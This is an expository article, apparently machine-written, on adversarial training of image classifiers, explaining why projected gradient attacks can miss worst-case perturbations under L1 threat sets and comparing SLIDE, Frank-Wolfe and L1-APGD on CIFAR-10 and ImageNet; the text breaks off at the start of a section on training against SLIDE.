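# Perturbation sets where projected gradient attacks miss the worst case

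## Adversarial training and the claim that projected gradient attacks suffice

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes from an MIT course, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) show a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels an airliner after an attacker adds noise too faint for a person to see. Adversarial training, one of the few defences that have held up against such attacks, generates adversarial examples while the model is learning and trains it to classify them correctly. The examples come from an attack, an algorithm that searches the permitted changes for a harmful one. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient of the model's error with respect to the input.

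Adversarial training is only as good as the attack used to find harmful changes during training. The influential paper "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" argues that, for small changes to every pixel of an image, projected gradient descent (PGD) is about as strong as any attack that uses gradients. But PGD can miss the harmful changes when an attacker instead changes a few pixels by a lot, flips entries in a table, deletes links in a graph or swaps words in a sentence.

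### Training against the worst allowed input

Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that make the average loss small. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the model's prediction for the input $x$ departs from the correct label $y$. Nothing in that objective refers to an attacker. Adversarial training therefore attaches to each input $x$ a threat set $S(x)$, the set of changed inputs an attacker may choose from, and minimizes the loss at the worst member of that set:

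$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x' \in S(x_i)} L(\theta, x', y_i)$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2017) made the min-max formulation from robust optimization the standard account of adversarial training. The outer minimization is ordinary training, and the inner maximization is the search for the allowed change to the input that raises the loss most.

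For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the usual threat set contains every valid image within a distance ε of the original:

$$S(x) = \{\, x' : \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon, \; 0 \le x'_j \le 1 \text{ for every pixel value } j \,\}$$

The size limit ε is the radius, and the norm is how size is measured. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one entry, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L0 norm is the number of changed entries. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common L∞ radius is 8/255, which lets an attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 steps on a 255-step scale.

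To update θ, the training algorithm needs the gradient of the inner maximum. By Danskin's theorem, a classical result on min-max problems, this gradient equals the ordinary gradient taken at the input where the maximum occurs. Each training step therefore finds the worst input in $S(x)$ and updates θ as if that input were the training example. Mądry and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to deep networks, which are not convex, but that the recipe works well in practice.

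The recipe requires finding the worst input. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves in an appendix that this is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs (units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero). The proof covers threat sets that only put a lower and an upper limit on each coordinate, as L∞ threat sets do. Exact solvers exist, but according to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), one of them could take a few hours to verify a single data point for a network with 5 inputs and 300 hidden neurons. The solver in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) was two to three orders of magnitude faster than its predecessors and could handle networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. That is fast enough to audit a finished model but too slow for adversarial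 training, which needs a new solution for every image at every update.

Adversarial training therefore uses an attack to approximate the inner maximum. The loss at the input the attack returns cannot exceed the true maximum, so training on that input reduces a lower bound on that maximum. If the bound is tight, this is nearly the same as minimizing the maximum itself. If it is loose, training can reduce the loss to almost zero at the points the attack visits while the loss remains high elsewhere in the same threat set.

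### The step and the projection

PGD starts at the original input, or at a random point of the threat set, and repeats two operations. It takes a step that raises the loss, and it then projects the result back into the threat set, that is, moves it to the nearest allowed point:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\left(x^{t} + v^{t}\right), \qquad v^{t} = \arg\max_{\|v\| \le \alpha} \; v^\top g^{t}$$

Here $g^t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at $x^t$, α is the step size and Π is the projection. The rule for $v^t$ treats the loss as linear near $x^t$, so a move by $v$ changes the loss by $v^\top g^t$. The steepest ascent step is the move of size at most α that maximizes this change, and its form depends on the norm used to measure size.

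Under the L∞ norm, every coordinate has its own allowance of α, and moving one leaves the others' allowances untouched. The best choice moves each coordinate by the full α in the direction of its gradient:

$$v = \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g)$$

Under the L2 norm the coordinates share one budget, and the best use of it is to move straight along the gradient, which gives the normalized gradient:

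$$v = \alpha \cdot \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

For an input with two coordinates, a gradient of (3, −4) and a step size of α = 1, the L∞ step is (1, −1), which raises the linearized loss by 7. The L2 step is (0.6, −0.8), which raises it by 5. The L∞ step uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a coordinate with a tiny gradient moves as far as the most sensitive one. Under the L1 norm, the same rule moves only the coordinate with the largest gradient entry, so the step is (0, −1) and raises the linearized loss by 4.

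The projections are equally simple for these two norms. For L∞, PGD clips each coordinate of the accumulated change δ to the range from −ε to ε, which takes a single call to a clamp function in the course notes of Wong (2022), in *Adversarial*. For L2, it leaves δ alone if its length is at most ε and otherwise multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, and implementations usually enforce this by clipping afterwards. For L∞, the result is still the exact projection, because the ball and the pixel range are both boxes. For L2, the result is an allowed point, because clipping can only make the change smaller, but it is not always the nearest allowed point.

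The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step version of PGD for L∞. It moves every coordinate by the whole radius, to a corner of the box. If the loss were linear across the threat set, that corner would maximize it. In a deep network, the gradient at the starting point often predicts the loss at the corner poorly, so Mądry and colleagues discourage the use of FGSM. PGD takes smaller steps and measures the gradient again after each. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses a typical recent set-up, with 20 steps of size ε/4 from a random start, so each coordinate can travel 5ε in total within a range 2ε wide. The evaluation repeats the attack from three random starts and keeps the most harmful result for each image.

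The step size affects how close a projected gradient attack comes to the worst case. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss tends to level off below the best attainable value. Their remedy, Auto-PGD (APGD), keeps the gradient step and the projection and adds a momentum term. It starts with a step size of 2ε so that it can search the whole set. At fixed checkpoints, if progress has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found so far.

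### What robust accuracy measures

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. It is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy because a better attack might succeed where these failed, whereas an adversarial example proves that an input is vulnerable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe this asymmetry in terms of the burden of proof, since an attacker needs only one successful attack and a defender has to show that none exists.

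In a few cases the bound can be compared with the true value. For one classifier of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the mixed-integer solver found an adversarial example within L∞ radius 0.1 for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest, so the true robust accuracy is 95.62%. Across all the networks in that work, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the solver also found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack had.

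For larger models, the only check is a stronger attack. Croce and Hein combined two versions of APGD with two attacks of other kinds into an ensemble called AutoAttack. One of the non-APGD attacks, Square Attack, uses random search and needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients. On more than 50 models from 35 papers, the ensemble gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. The measured robust accuracy also depends on the loss function the attack maximizes. On 43 models trained for L∞ robustness, the best-performing version of ordinary PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% when it maximized cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and 50.42% when it maximized the gap between the best wrong class score and the correct one.

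Projected gradient descent (PGD) sometimes greatly overestimates a model's robustness. False robustness is high robust accuracy against one attack that disappears under a stronger attack in the same threat set. Its most common cause is gradient masking, where the model's gradients carry no useful information, so gradient attacks fail even though adversarial inputs exist. A very confident classifier can mask its gradients because, when it assigns the correct class a probability close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 model by dividing all its class scores by the same constant, which leaves every decision unchanged. Before the division, the gradient was zero in almost every coordinate and PGD was almost ineffective. Afterwards, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate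 of the model's robustness.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They also listed symptoms that an evaluator can look for:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradients beats one that has it.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
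- A larger radius does not make attacks more successful.
- An attack with no size limit at all still fails on some inputs.

Adversarial training can itself produce a model with masked gradients if the training attack is weak. The best-known case is training with FGSM, which is attractive because PGD training often takes about ten times as much computation. *Fast is better than free* (2020) introduced the name catastrophic overfitting for the sudden fall to 0% in accuracy against PGD on the training data that can occur during FGSM training. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes an example with a CIFAR-10 network and a radius of 8/255. Around epoch 13 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), test accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack collapses, while accuracy against FGSM jumps on both training and test images. A researcher who tracked only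 FGSM accuracy would think the network had improved. The network has overfitted to the attack rather than to the training images, and *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) traces the collapse to gradient masking. Large random starting points for FGSM and early stopping both help. Researchers still treat the problem as a limitation of plain FGSM training, as in *SORA* (2026).

### The universality claim

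A weak training attack can mislead badly, so the case for PGD needed an argument that PGD is strong enough. Madry et al. made the universality claim, which is that robustness to PGD gives robustness to all attacks that use first-order information, meaning the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. In the abstract they call their methods "reliable and, in a certain sense, universal" and propose "robustness against a first-order adversary as a natural security guarantee". In the preprint's abstract, the guarantee would protect against "any adversary", but in the version for the 2018 conference it would protect only against "a well-defined class of adversaries".

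The evidence came from an experiment with random restarts. The inner maximization is not concave, so gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum, where no small move raises the loss, while a much higher maximum exists elsewhere. Madry et al. took five examples from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 evaluation sets, started PGD many times from uniformly random points around each one, and let every run continue until the loss stopped rising. They plotted histograms of the final losses for a normally trained network and an adversarially trained one. For the adversarially trained networks, the final losses were much smaller and very close together, with no outliers, so none of the starts had found a far worse input than the rest.

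Two further observations supported the use of PGD in training. The adversarial loss fell steadily during training, which suggested that the min-max problem was being solved at least approximately. Networks trained on PGD examples were also far more robust than networks trained on FGSM examples if they were large enough, but PGD training failed to find a useful decision boundary with small networks.

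The histograms record the loss at the points where PGD stops. The universality claim is an inference from these values, and it has two parts. First, if thousands of PGD runs end at about the same loss, there is probably no much higher maximum that a gradient method could easily reach. Second, other first-order attacks are in the same position as PGD because they have access to the same gradients. Neither part rules out higher maxima, and Mądry and colleagues state in the lecture notes that much larger ones may exist that PGD cannot find. The guarantee therefore covers only attackers who rely on gradients.

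The restart experiment used L∞ threat sets on two image datasets. The claim drawn from it is about a class of attacks and does not limit the shape of the threat set. PGD can also run on other sets, provided they have a step rule and a projection. Athalye and colleagues soon gave the claim independent support within L∞. Their attack on the CIFAR-10 model of Madry et al. at radius 0.031 reduced its accuracy to 47%. They concluded that the model's gradients were not masked and that their results did not invalidate the original claims. They also cautioned that training only on L∞ examples gives limited robustness against attacks bounded in a different norm.

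## L1 attacks on images and the part of the set they missed

An L1 radius limits the total size of the changes to an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 coordinates between 0 and 1. At the common L1 radius of 12, an attacker can take twelve black coordinates to full brightness, change every coordinate by about 1/255, or do anything in between.

To attack this set, PGD needs a step and a projection that fit its shape. These were standard for L∞ and L2 by 2018, but researchers were still using different versions for L1 in 2021. That year, Croce and Hein found in *Mind the Box* that the two L1 versions of PGD then in use were weaker than other kinds of L1 attack. They traced much of the weakness to how both versions handled the limits on pixel values. Both worked with the L1 ball, the set of all changes whose absolute values sum to at most ε, and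 applied the pixel limits only afterwards.

### Why the textbook step changes one coordinate

Under the L1 norm, all the coordinates of a steepest ascent step $v$ draw on one budget α, and a unit of change spent on coordinate $i$ raises the linearized loss by $|g_i|$, the size of its gradient entry. The total therefore has a simple ceiling:

$$v^\top g \;\le\; \sum_i |v_i|\,|g_i| \;\le\; \max_i |g_i| \sum_i |v_i| \;\le\; \alpha \max_i |g_i|$$

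The step reaches the ceiling by spending the whole budget on the coordinate $j$ with the largest gradient entry:

$$v = \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_j)\, e_j$$

Here $e_j$ is the vector with a one in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Moving any of the budget to a coordinate whose gradient entry is smaller in magnitude would give a smaller first-order increase in the loss.

The textbook L1 step is very slow for attacking images because it changes only one coordinate but still requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. A ten-step L∞ attack moves all 3,072 coordinates ten times, while a ten-step L1 attack with the textbook step changes at most ten of them.

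The textbook step can also stall when the coordinate with the largest gradient entry is already at full brightness and the gradient points towards increasing it further. The step pushes the coordinate above 1, clipping returns it to 1, and the next iteration does the same if the gradient has not changed.

### Denser steps, and an attack without a projection

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, replaced the one-coordinate step with one that changes many coordinates at once. Their attack, Sparse L1 Descent (SLIDE), sorts the gradient entries by size and keeps those at or above a chosen percentile $P_q$. Each of these coordinates moves by the same amount, in the direction of its gradient:

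$$e_i = \begin{cases} \operatorname{sign}(g_i) & \text{if } |g_i| \ge P_q(|g|) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad \delta \leftarrow \Pi\left(\delta + \gamma\, \frac{e}{\|e\|_1}\right)$$

δ is the accumulated change, γ is the step size, and Π is the projection onto the L1 ball. At the 99th percentile, the usual setting on CIFAR-10, SLIDE updates about 31 coordinates per step. At radius 12, Croce and Hein ran it with a step size of 3.06, which moves each of those coordinates by about 0.1. To avoid stalling, SLIDE also skips any coordinate at the limit of the pixel range whose gradient points outside it.

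The projection onto the L1 ball shrinks every change by a common amount λ and sets to zero any change smaller than λ:

$$\delta_i \leftarrow \operatorname{sign}(\delta_i)\, \max(|\delta_i| - \lambda,\; 0)$$

If the changes already add up to ε or less, λ is zero. Otherwise, λ is the value that makes them add up to exactly ε. The projection can therefore return a coordinate to its original value, which the L∞ and L2 projections cannot do. The number of coordinates a perturbation changes (the size of its support) depends on both the step and the projection.

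Tramèr and Boneh compared SLIDE with the textbook step on undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, running the attacks for up to 1,000 steps. With a suitable percentile, SLIDE reached a far higher loss. It also came close to EAD, an older attack that needs more computation and searches for a small adversarial change by optimizing a mix of the L1 and L2 norms. On a CIFAR-10 model with L∞ training, at an L1 radius of 2000/255 (about 7.8), robust accuracy was 19.4% under SLIDE and 17.6% under EAD.

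The user still has to choose the percentile. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, drew it at random instead. At each step, their attack picks a whole number $k$ between 5 and 20 and moves $k$ coordinates by α/k each, where α is the step size. It excludes coordinates that the step would push out of the pixel range. With their step size of 1 at radius 12, each chosen coordinate moves by between 0.05 and 0.2. Maini et al. reported that the randomness reduced gradient masking.

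Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, avoided the projection altogether. They considered projecting onto an L1 ball with pixel limits too complicated, so they used the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a method from the 1950s that only has to maximize linear functions over the allowed set. At step $t$, the attack measures the gradient, finds the allowed image $\hat{x}$ that maximizes the linearized loss over the whole set, and moves part of the way towards it:

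$$x^{(t)} = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{t}\right) x^{(t-1)} + \tfrac{1}{t}\, \hat{x}$$

The set is convex, so a weighted average of two allowed images is also allowed, and the attack never leaves the set. The drawback of the shrinking step size is that after 100 steps, the result is the plain average of 100 target images, so the target from the first gradient counts as much as the target from the last.

Tramèr and Boneh tested a Frank-Wolfe L1 attack from another 2019 paper by the same researchers and found it much weaker than SLIDE. They suspected the cause was its step size of order 1/t, which suits convex problems. On the non-convex loss of a neural network, this step size puts too much weight on the early steps and may leave the attack in a poor local optimum. They did not test that explanation separately.

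### The set inside the pixel limits

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so the real threat set is the part of the L1 ball inside the box $[0,1]^d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The box matters much more for L1 than for the other norms. An L∞ perturbation of radius 8/255 can push a coordinate out of the pixel range only if the coordinate starts within 8/255 of a limit. Each corner of an L1 ball of radius 12 changes a single coordinate by 12, but no coordinate can move by more than 1. On CIFAR-10, all 6,144 corners of the ball therefore lie outside the real set, and the textbook step always points toward one of them.

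To find the correct step, Croce and Hein solved the linear problem again with the pixel limits included. Let $z_i$ be the room that coordinate $i$ has in the direction of its gradient. The room is $1 - x_i$ if the gradient entry is positive and $x_i$ if it is negative. A unit of budget still earns $|g_i|$ on coordinate $i$, but the coordinate can now absorb only $z_i$ units. If some of the budget sits on one coordinate while another with a larger gradient entry still has room, moving it there raises the total. The best step therefore fills the coordinates in order of gradient size, each up to its pixel limit, until the budget runs out. With the coordinates numbered in that order, it is

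$$\delta^*_i = \operatorname{sign}(g_i) \cdot \begin{cases} z_i & \text{for } i < k \\ \varepsilon - \sum_{j<k} z_j & \text{for } i = k \\ 0 & \text{for } i > k \end{cases}$$

where $k$ is the first position at which the combined room reaches ε. Every changed coordinate except the last ends up fully black or fully bright.

Suppose an image has three coordinates, $x = (0.9, 0.4, 0.2)$, with a radius of 1 and a gradient of $(3, 2, 1)$. The textbook step is $(1, 0, 0)$. The first coordinate can increase by only 0.1 before it reaches 1, so clipping cuts the step to $(0.1, 0, 0)$, and the linearized loss rises by 0.3. The correct step puts 0.1 on the first coordinate, 0.6 on the second and the remaining 0.3 on the third, which raises the linearized loss by 0.3 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.8, six times as much. A SLIDE-style step that splits the budget equally between the two largest gradient entries becomes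 $(0.1, 0.5, 0)$ after clipping and raises the linearized loss by 1.3. Splitting the budget equally among all three also gives 1.3.

The example shows that the steepest step within the pixel limits is dense. This explains why denser steps worked better than the textbook step, even though they were chosen for speed.

How dense it is depends on the room available. Croce and Hein calculated the expected number of changed coordinates for an image whose values are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1. The room of each coordinate is then also uniform between 0 and 1, whichever way its gradient points. The number of coordinates $k$ exceeds $m$ exactly when the first $m$ rooms add up to less than ε, so

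$$\mathbb{E}[k] = \sum_{m=0}^{d-1} P(z_1 + \dots + z_m < \varepsilon)$$

At radius 12, the expected number of coordinates is about 24.67, according to the known formula for the distribution of a sum of uniform variables. A quick calculation gives the same answer. Each coordinate has room for half a unit on average, so 12 units fill about 24 coordinates. The last coordinate usually has some room left over, a third of a unit on average, so the combined room is 12.33 units and the expected number of coordinates is twice that.

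Pixel values in real photographs are neither uniform nor independent, so 24.67 is only a guide. If every chosen coordinate were black and its gradient positive, 12 coordinates would use up the budget. If the largest gradient entries pointed towards white in an already bright region, the step could spread over far more coordinates. The right number depends on the image and the gradient, but SLIDE updates the same share of the coordinates every time.

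The Frank-Wolfe attack of Kang and colleagues had already used this calculation two years earlier. To find its target image, it sorts the coordinates by gradient size and moves as many as the budget allows to the limits of their range. In the three-coordinate example, its target is exactly the correct step. But the attack lacks a good way to use the target, because it averages each new target with all the old ones.

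### Projecting onto the ball and then clipping

SLIDE and the attack of Maini and colleagues both project in two stages, first moving the image to the nearest point of the L1 ball and then clipping every coordinate to the pixel range. As with L2, the result is always an allowed image, so the error never produced an invalid adversarial example that might have revealed it.

However, the two-stage method wastes budget. The ball projection sets λ based on the full size of every change, including the part beyond the pixel limit. This makes λ too large, so the other changes shrink more than necessary. Clipping then removes the part beyond the pixel limit without restoring the other changes.

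The exact projection counts only what each coordinate can hold. Let $u$ be the point to be projected and $\gamma_i$ the room of coordinate $i$ in the direction of its change. Croce and Hein showed that the size of the projected change is

$$w_i = \max\left(0,\; \min(|u_i - x_i| - \lambda,\; \gamma_i)\right)$$

with λ = 0 if the changes fit the budget once the pixel limits have cut them, and otherwise with the λ that makes the $w_i$ add up to ε. As λ grows, their sum falls along straight segments. An algorithm can sort the 2d values of λ at which the slope changes, go through them in order and stop at the segment that contains the answer. The running time is of order $d \log d$, the same as for the ball alone, so the operation that Kang and colleagues had avoided turned out to be cheap. A 2019 preprint by Wang and colleagues had already derived the form of the solution, but without an algorithm.

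For the earlier image $x = (0.9, 0.4, 0.2)$ with radius 1, suppose an attack has stepped to $x + (1, 0.5, 0.3)$. The changes add up to 1.8. The ball projection subtracts about 0.27 from each, which leaves (0.73, 0.23, 0.03), and clipping then cuts the first change to 0.1. The final change has an L1 size of 0.37, little more than a third of the radius. Exact projection cuts the first change to 0.1 at the start, which gives (0.1, 0.5, 0.3). This change has an L1 size of 0.9, so it needs no further shrinking. With the gradient (3, 2, 1), it raises the linearized loss by 1.6, compared with 0.8 for the two-stage method.

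If the step goes further, to $x + (1, 0.9, 0.6)$, the exact projection also has to shrink it. With λ = 0.3, it returns (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), which uses the whole budget and equals the steepest step from the previous section. The two-stage method uses λ = 0.5 and returns (0.1, 0.4, 0.1), which has a size of 0.6.

Croce and Hein proved that the two-stage method never returns a larger change than the exact projection, and that it returns a strictly smaller one whenever the ball projection leaves the pixel range and the exact projection uses the full radius. They also simulated attack steps on random images at radius 12. When a step changed fewer than about 50 coordinates, the two-stage method placed the image well inside the threat set, while the exact projection kept it on the surface. SLIDE changes 31 coordinates per step. Because the most harmful points tend to lie on the surface, SLIDE had difficulty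 reaching large parts of the set where those points were likely to be.

The projection was only part of the problem. When Croce and Hein put the exact projection into the two older attacks and changed nothing else, those attacks improved only slightly. Their own attack gained much more from it.

### L1-APGD

Their attack, L1-APGD, adapts Auto-PGD to the cut ball. It uses the exact projection but not the exact steepest step, which would update only about 25 of 3,072 coordinates at a time and make progress too slow for an attack with 100 iterations or fewer. L1-APGD takes SLIDE's kind of step, moving the coordinates with the largest gradient entries by equal amounts, and changes the number of coordinates as it goes.

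The first steps update a fifth of all coordinates, about 614 on CIFAR-10. The initial step size equals the radius, so a step at radius 12 moves each of those coordinates by about 0.02, or 5/255. After every 4% of the iterations, the attack counts the coordinates changed by the best perturbation so far and divides that count by 1.5 to set how many coordinates the next steps update. Later steps thus move fewer coordinates, each by a larger amount.

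The step size depends on the same count. If the count has fallen by more than 5% since the last checkpoint, the attack is still finding sparser perturbations, so it resets the step size to the full radius and restarts from the best point. If the count has levelled off, the step size is probably too large for further progress, so the attack divides it by 1.5, down to a minimum of a tenth of the radius. These rules don't use the calculated figure of 24.67 coordinates, but the updates in the final iterations still covered about 2ε coordinates on average, though the number varied between models.

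Another version of L1-APGD starts in larger sets. The inputs with the highest loss probably lie on low-dimensional faces of the threat set, which are hard to find from inside it, but they are in the interior of a larger ball. The attack therefore spends the first 30% of its iterations at radius 3ε, the next 30% at 2ε and the last 40% at ε, and projects the result onto the smaller set at each change. For ε = 12, the search begins at radius 36. Every set respects the pixel limits, and the attack reports only images from the final one.

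L1-APGD has no settings for the user to choose and takes only slightly longer than SLIDE. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a small residual network, 100 iterations took 27 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for SLIDE and 149 seconds for the Brendel & Bethge attack (B&B). B&B starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary towards the original.

### Comparisons on fixed models

Croce and Hein ran the attacks against the same trained classifiers, so every difference in robust accuracy came from the attack. They plotted the whole search for two CIFAR-10 models, one with L2 training and the other trained with L1-APGD. On both, the loss found by SLIDE and the attack of Maini and colleagues rose quickly and then levelled off. Even without starting at larger radii, L1-APGD reached a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy in 25 steps than either of them did in 100. Starting at larger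 radii improved the results further.

The wider comparison covered twelve CIFAR-10 models at radius 12, with 1,000 test images each and 100 iterations for most attacks. L1-APGD left a lower robust accuracy than every other attack on eleven of the models, and it beat the next-best attack by more than 4 percentage points on six. The largest gap to SLIDE was on a model with L2 training, where robust accuracy was 48.8% under SLIDE and 37.1% under L1-APGD.

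On the same eleven models, Croce and Hein found that SLIDE with ten random restarts of 100 iterations each still left a higher robust accuracy than a single 100-iteration run of L1-APGD. Restarts help an attack that sometimes gets stuck, but they do not change how many coordinates SLIDE perturbs in each step or how it projects.

They also varied the share of coordinates that SLIDE updates. The table shows the robust accuracy, in percent, of four of the twelve models after a single 100-iteration run. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

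| Model | SLIDE, 0.1% | SLIDE, 0.3% | SLIDE, 1% | SLIDE, 3% | SLIDE, 10% | L1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 training, ResNet-18 | 47.0 | 37.6 | 32.3 | 45.2 | 65.2 | 27.1 |
| L∞ training, WideResNet-28-10 | 41.4 | 29.9 | 19.7 | 24.2 | 64.4 | 13.1 |
| L∞, L2 and L1 training together, ResNet-18 | 63.6 | 58.5 | 53.2 | 51.7 | 62.2 | 49.7 |
| Defence with masked gradients, DenseNet-121 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 33.3 | 36.1 | 45.4 | 41.4 |

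Updating the default 1% of coordinates was best on eight of the twelve models, 3% was best on three, and 0.1% was best on one. On the L2-trained model, updating 10% gave a robust accuracy of 65.2%, twice what the default gave. Even with the best of the five values chosen for each model, SLIDE did worse than L1-APGD on eleven models. On ImageNet, whose images are much larger, Croce and Hein had to retune SLIDE to 0.1%. L1-APGD without retuning left a robust accuracy of 6.3% on an L∞-trained ImageNet model at radius 60, compared with 11.5% for SLIDE.

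The exception was a defence with heavily masked gradients, shown in the last row. The best version of SLIDE left its accuracy at 28.2%, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 20.2%. Square Attack also had to be adapted to the L1 set. The L2 version places its random changes on the surface of the ball and then clips them to the pixel range. A direct L1 copy performed poorly because handling the pixel limits in this order explores the L1 set badly. Croce and Hein instead enlarged each candidate change by a factor of three and projected it exactly, which made the perturbations sparser and the attack stronger.

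The combined attack, L1-AutoAttack, runs L1-APGD with two loss functions, then FAB, which looks for the smallest adversarial change, and finally the L1 version of Square Attack.

Croce and Hein also ran five older attacks with more than twice the total budget of L1-AutoAttack, counting an image as broken if any of the five succeeded. On four of the twelve models, the five together left a lower robust accuracy than L1-AutoAttack, by at most 0.7 percentage points. With ten restarts, B&B nearly matched L1-APGD. On most of the models, then, several differently designed attacks agreed closely, which is better evidence about the true worst case than agreement between restarts of one attack. The weaknesses of the older steps had much larger consequences for models trained against an L1 attack, as the next section describes.

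### Whether the changes need to be large

The step calculation suggests that a strong L1 attack should push a few coordinates to their limits. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much L1 attacks depend on doing so. They kept the L1 budget fixed and added a cap $c$ on the change to any one coordinate:

$$\|\delta\|_1 \le B, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le c, \qquad x + \delta \in [0,1]^d$$

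A cap of 1 on the change to each coordinate gives the ordinary L1 set, and any smaller cap gives a subset of it. The exact projection stays the same, except that the cap replaces each coordinate's room wherever the cap is smaller. With a budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255, an attack has to change at least 64 coordinates to use the whole budget.

Shirian and colleagues tested six undefended classifiers, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They attacked each model with L1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN, which searches for the smallest successful change. The L1 budget was 4 on the CIFAR datasets and 20 on ImageNet. For each of the 18 combinations of model and attack, they lowered the cap in steps from 1 to 2/255 and recorded the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate.

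The chosen cap was 32/255 or lower in all 18 combinations and 8/255 or lower in 11. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest change to any coordinate fell by a median of 80%. Against an ImageNet residual network, L1-APGD succeeded on 89.0% of images without a cap and 85.0% with a cap of 4/255.

The perturbations also spread over more coordinates. The researchers measured this with the effective support, $\|\delta\|_1^2 / \|\delta\|_2^2$, which equals the number of changed coordinates when all the changes have the same size and is smaller when a few dominate. Its median nearly tripled. An attack might look less concentrated because it uses less of its L1 budget, so they reran the uncapped attack on each image with the same total L1 change as the capped attack. For L1-APGD on a CIFAR-10 network, the median effective support was still only 37 without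 the cap, compared with 90 with the cap.

Even the uncapped figure of 37 coordinates is far above the 9 or so that the step calculation gives for a budget of 4 on random images. The calculation treats the loss as linear across the whole set. In a real network the gradient changes with the image, and L1-APGD recomputes it at every step, so it is not surprising that the perturbation spreads over more coordinates.

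The choice of models limits what the result shows about worst cases. An undefended classifier has adversarial examples almost everywhere, even within the small L∞ radii that researchers normally use, so an attack that can no longer use concentrated perturbations can easily find others. On a model adversarially trained with L1 perturbations, L1-APGD still kept at least 95% of its success under a cap of 32/255, but on two L∞-trained transformers, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, it could not do so under any cap tested. This is plausible because L∞ training teaches a model to resist small changes to every coordinate, so an attack is left with large changes to a few.

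The comparison is also harder to interpret for SLIDE than for the other attacks, because SLIDE used its original projection when there was no cap and the exact projection when there was one. Part of the success it retained may come from the better projection.

A control experiment showed the same problem with clipping in a more extreme form. Shirian and colleagues clipped finished, uncapped perturbations for a CIFAR-10 network to 16/255. L1-APGD's success rate was 46.7% after clipping, compared with 92.2% when the attack enforced the cap at every step. For FMN, the rates were 3.8% and 91.9%. Clipping at the end removes changes the attack needed to succeed, while projecting at every step lets it use the same budget elsewhere.

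The experiment also revealed a weakness in L1-APGD itself. On an ImageNet vision transformer, the attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. The capped set lies inside the uncapped one, so any adversarial example found with the cap is also valid without it. On at least 15% of the images, the uncapped attack therefore missed an adversarial example that the same algorithm could find by searching the smaller set.

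Each of those attacks had a single run of 100 steps, so Shirian and colleagues repeated L1-APGD up to five times with different random seeds, using 700 images and the ImageNet residual network. The success rate rose from 88.7% to 92.4% without a cap and from 92.7% to 94.4% with a cap of 64/255. The restarts therefore narrowed the gap from 4 percentage points to 2.

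## Training against a weak L1 attack on CIFAR-10

Evaluating a finished model with a weak attack overestimates its robust accuracy by some points. A weak attack can do more damage during adversarial training, because the network's parameters keep adjusting to it. Tramèr and Boneh warned in 2019 that training on weak attacks gives no robustness, and designed SLIDE to be strong and fast enough for training. In 2021, Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 network on SLIDE and found that it had almost no robustness to L1 perturbations.

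### The collapse under SLIDE

Croce and Hein used the standard settings of radius 12, ten SLIDE steps per image, and 1% of the coordinates (31 of 3,072) in each step. They trained for 30 epochs and measured robust accuracy throughout, on training and test images, against the same ten-step SLIDE and a 100-iteration L1-APGD.

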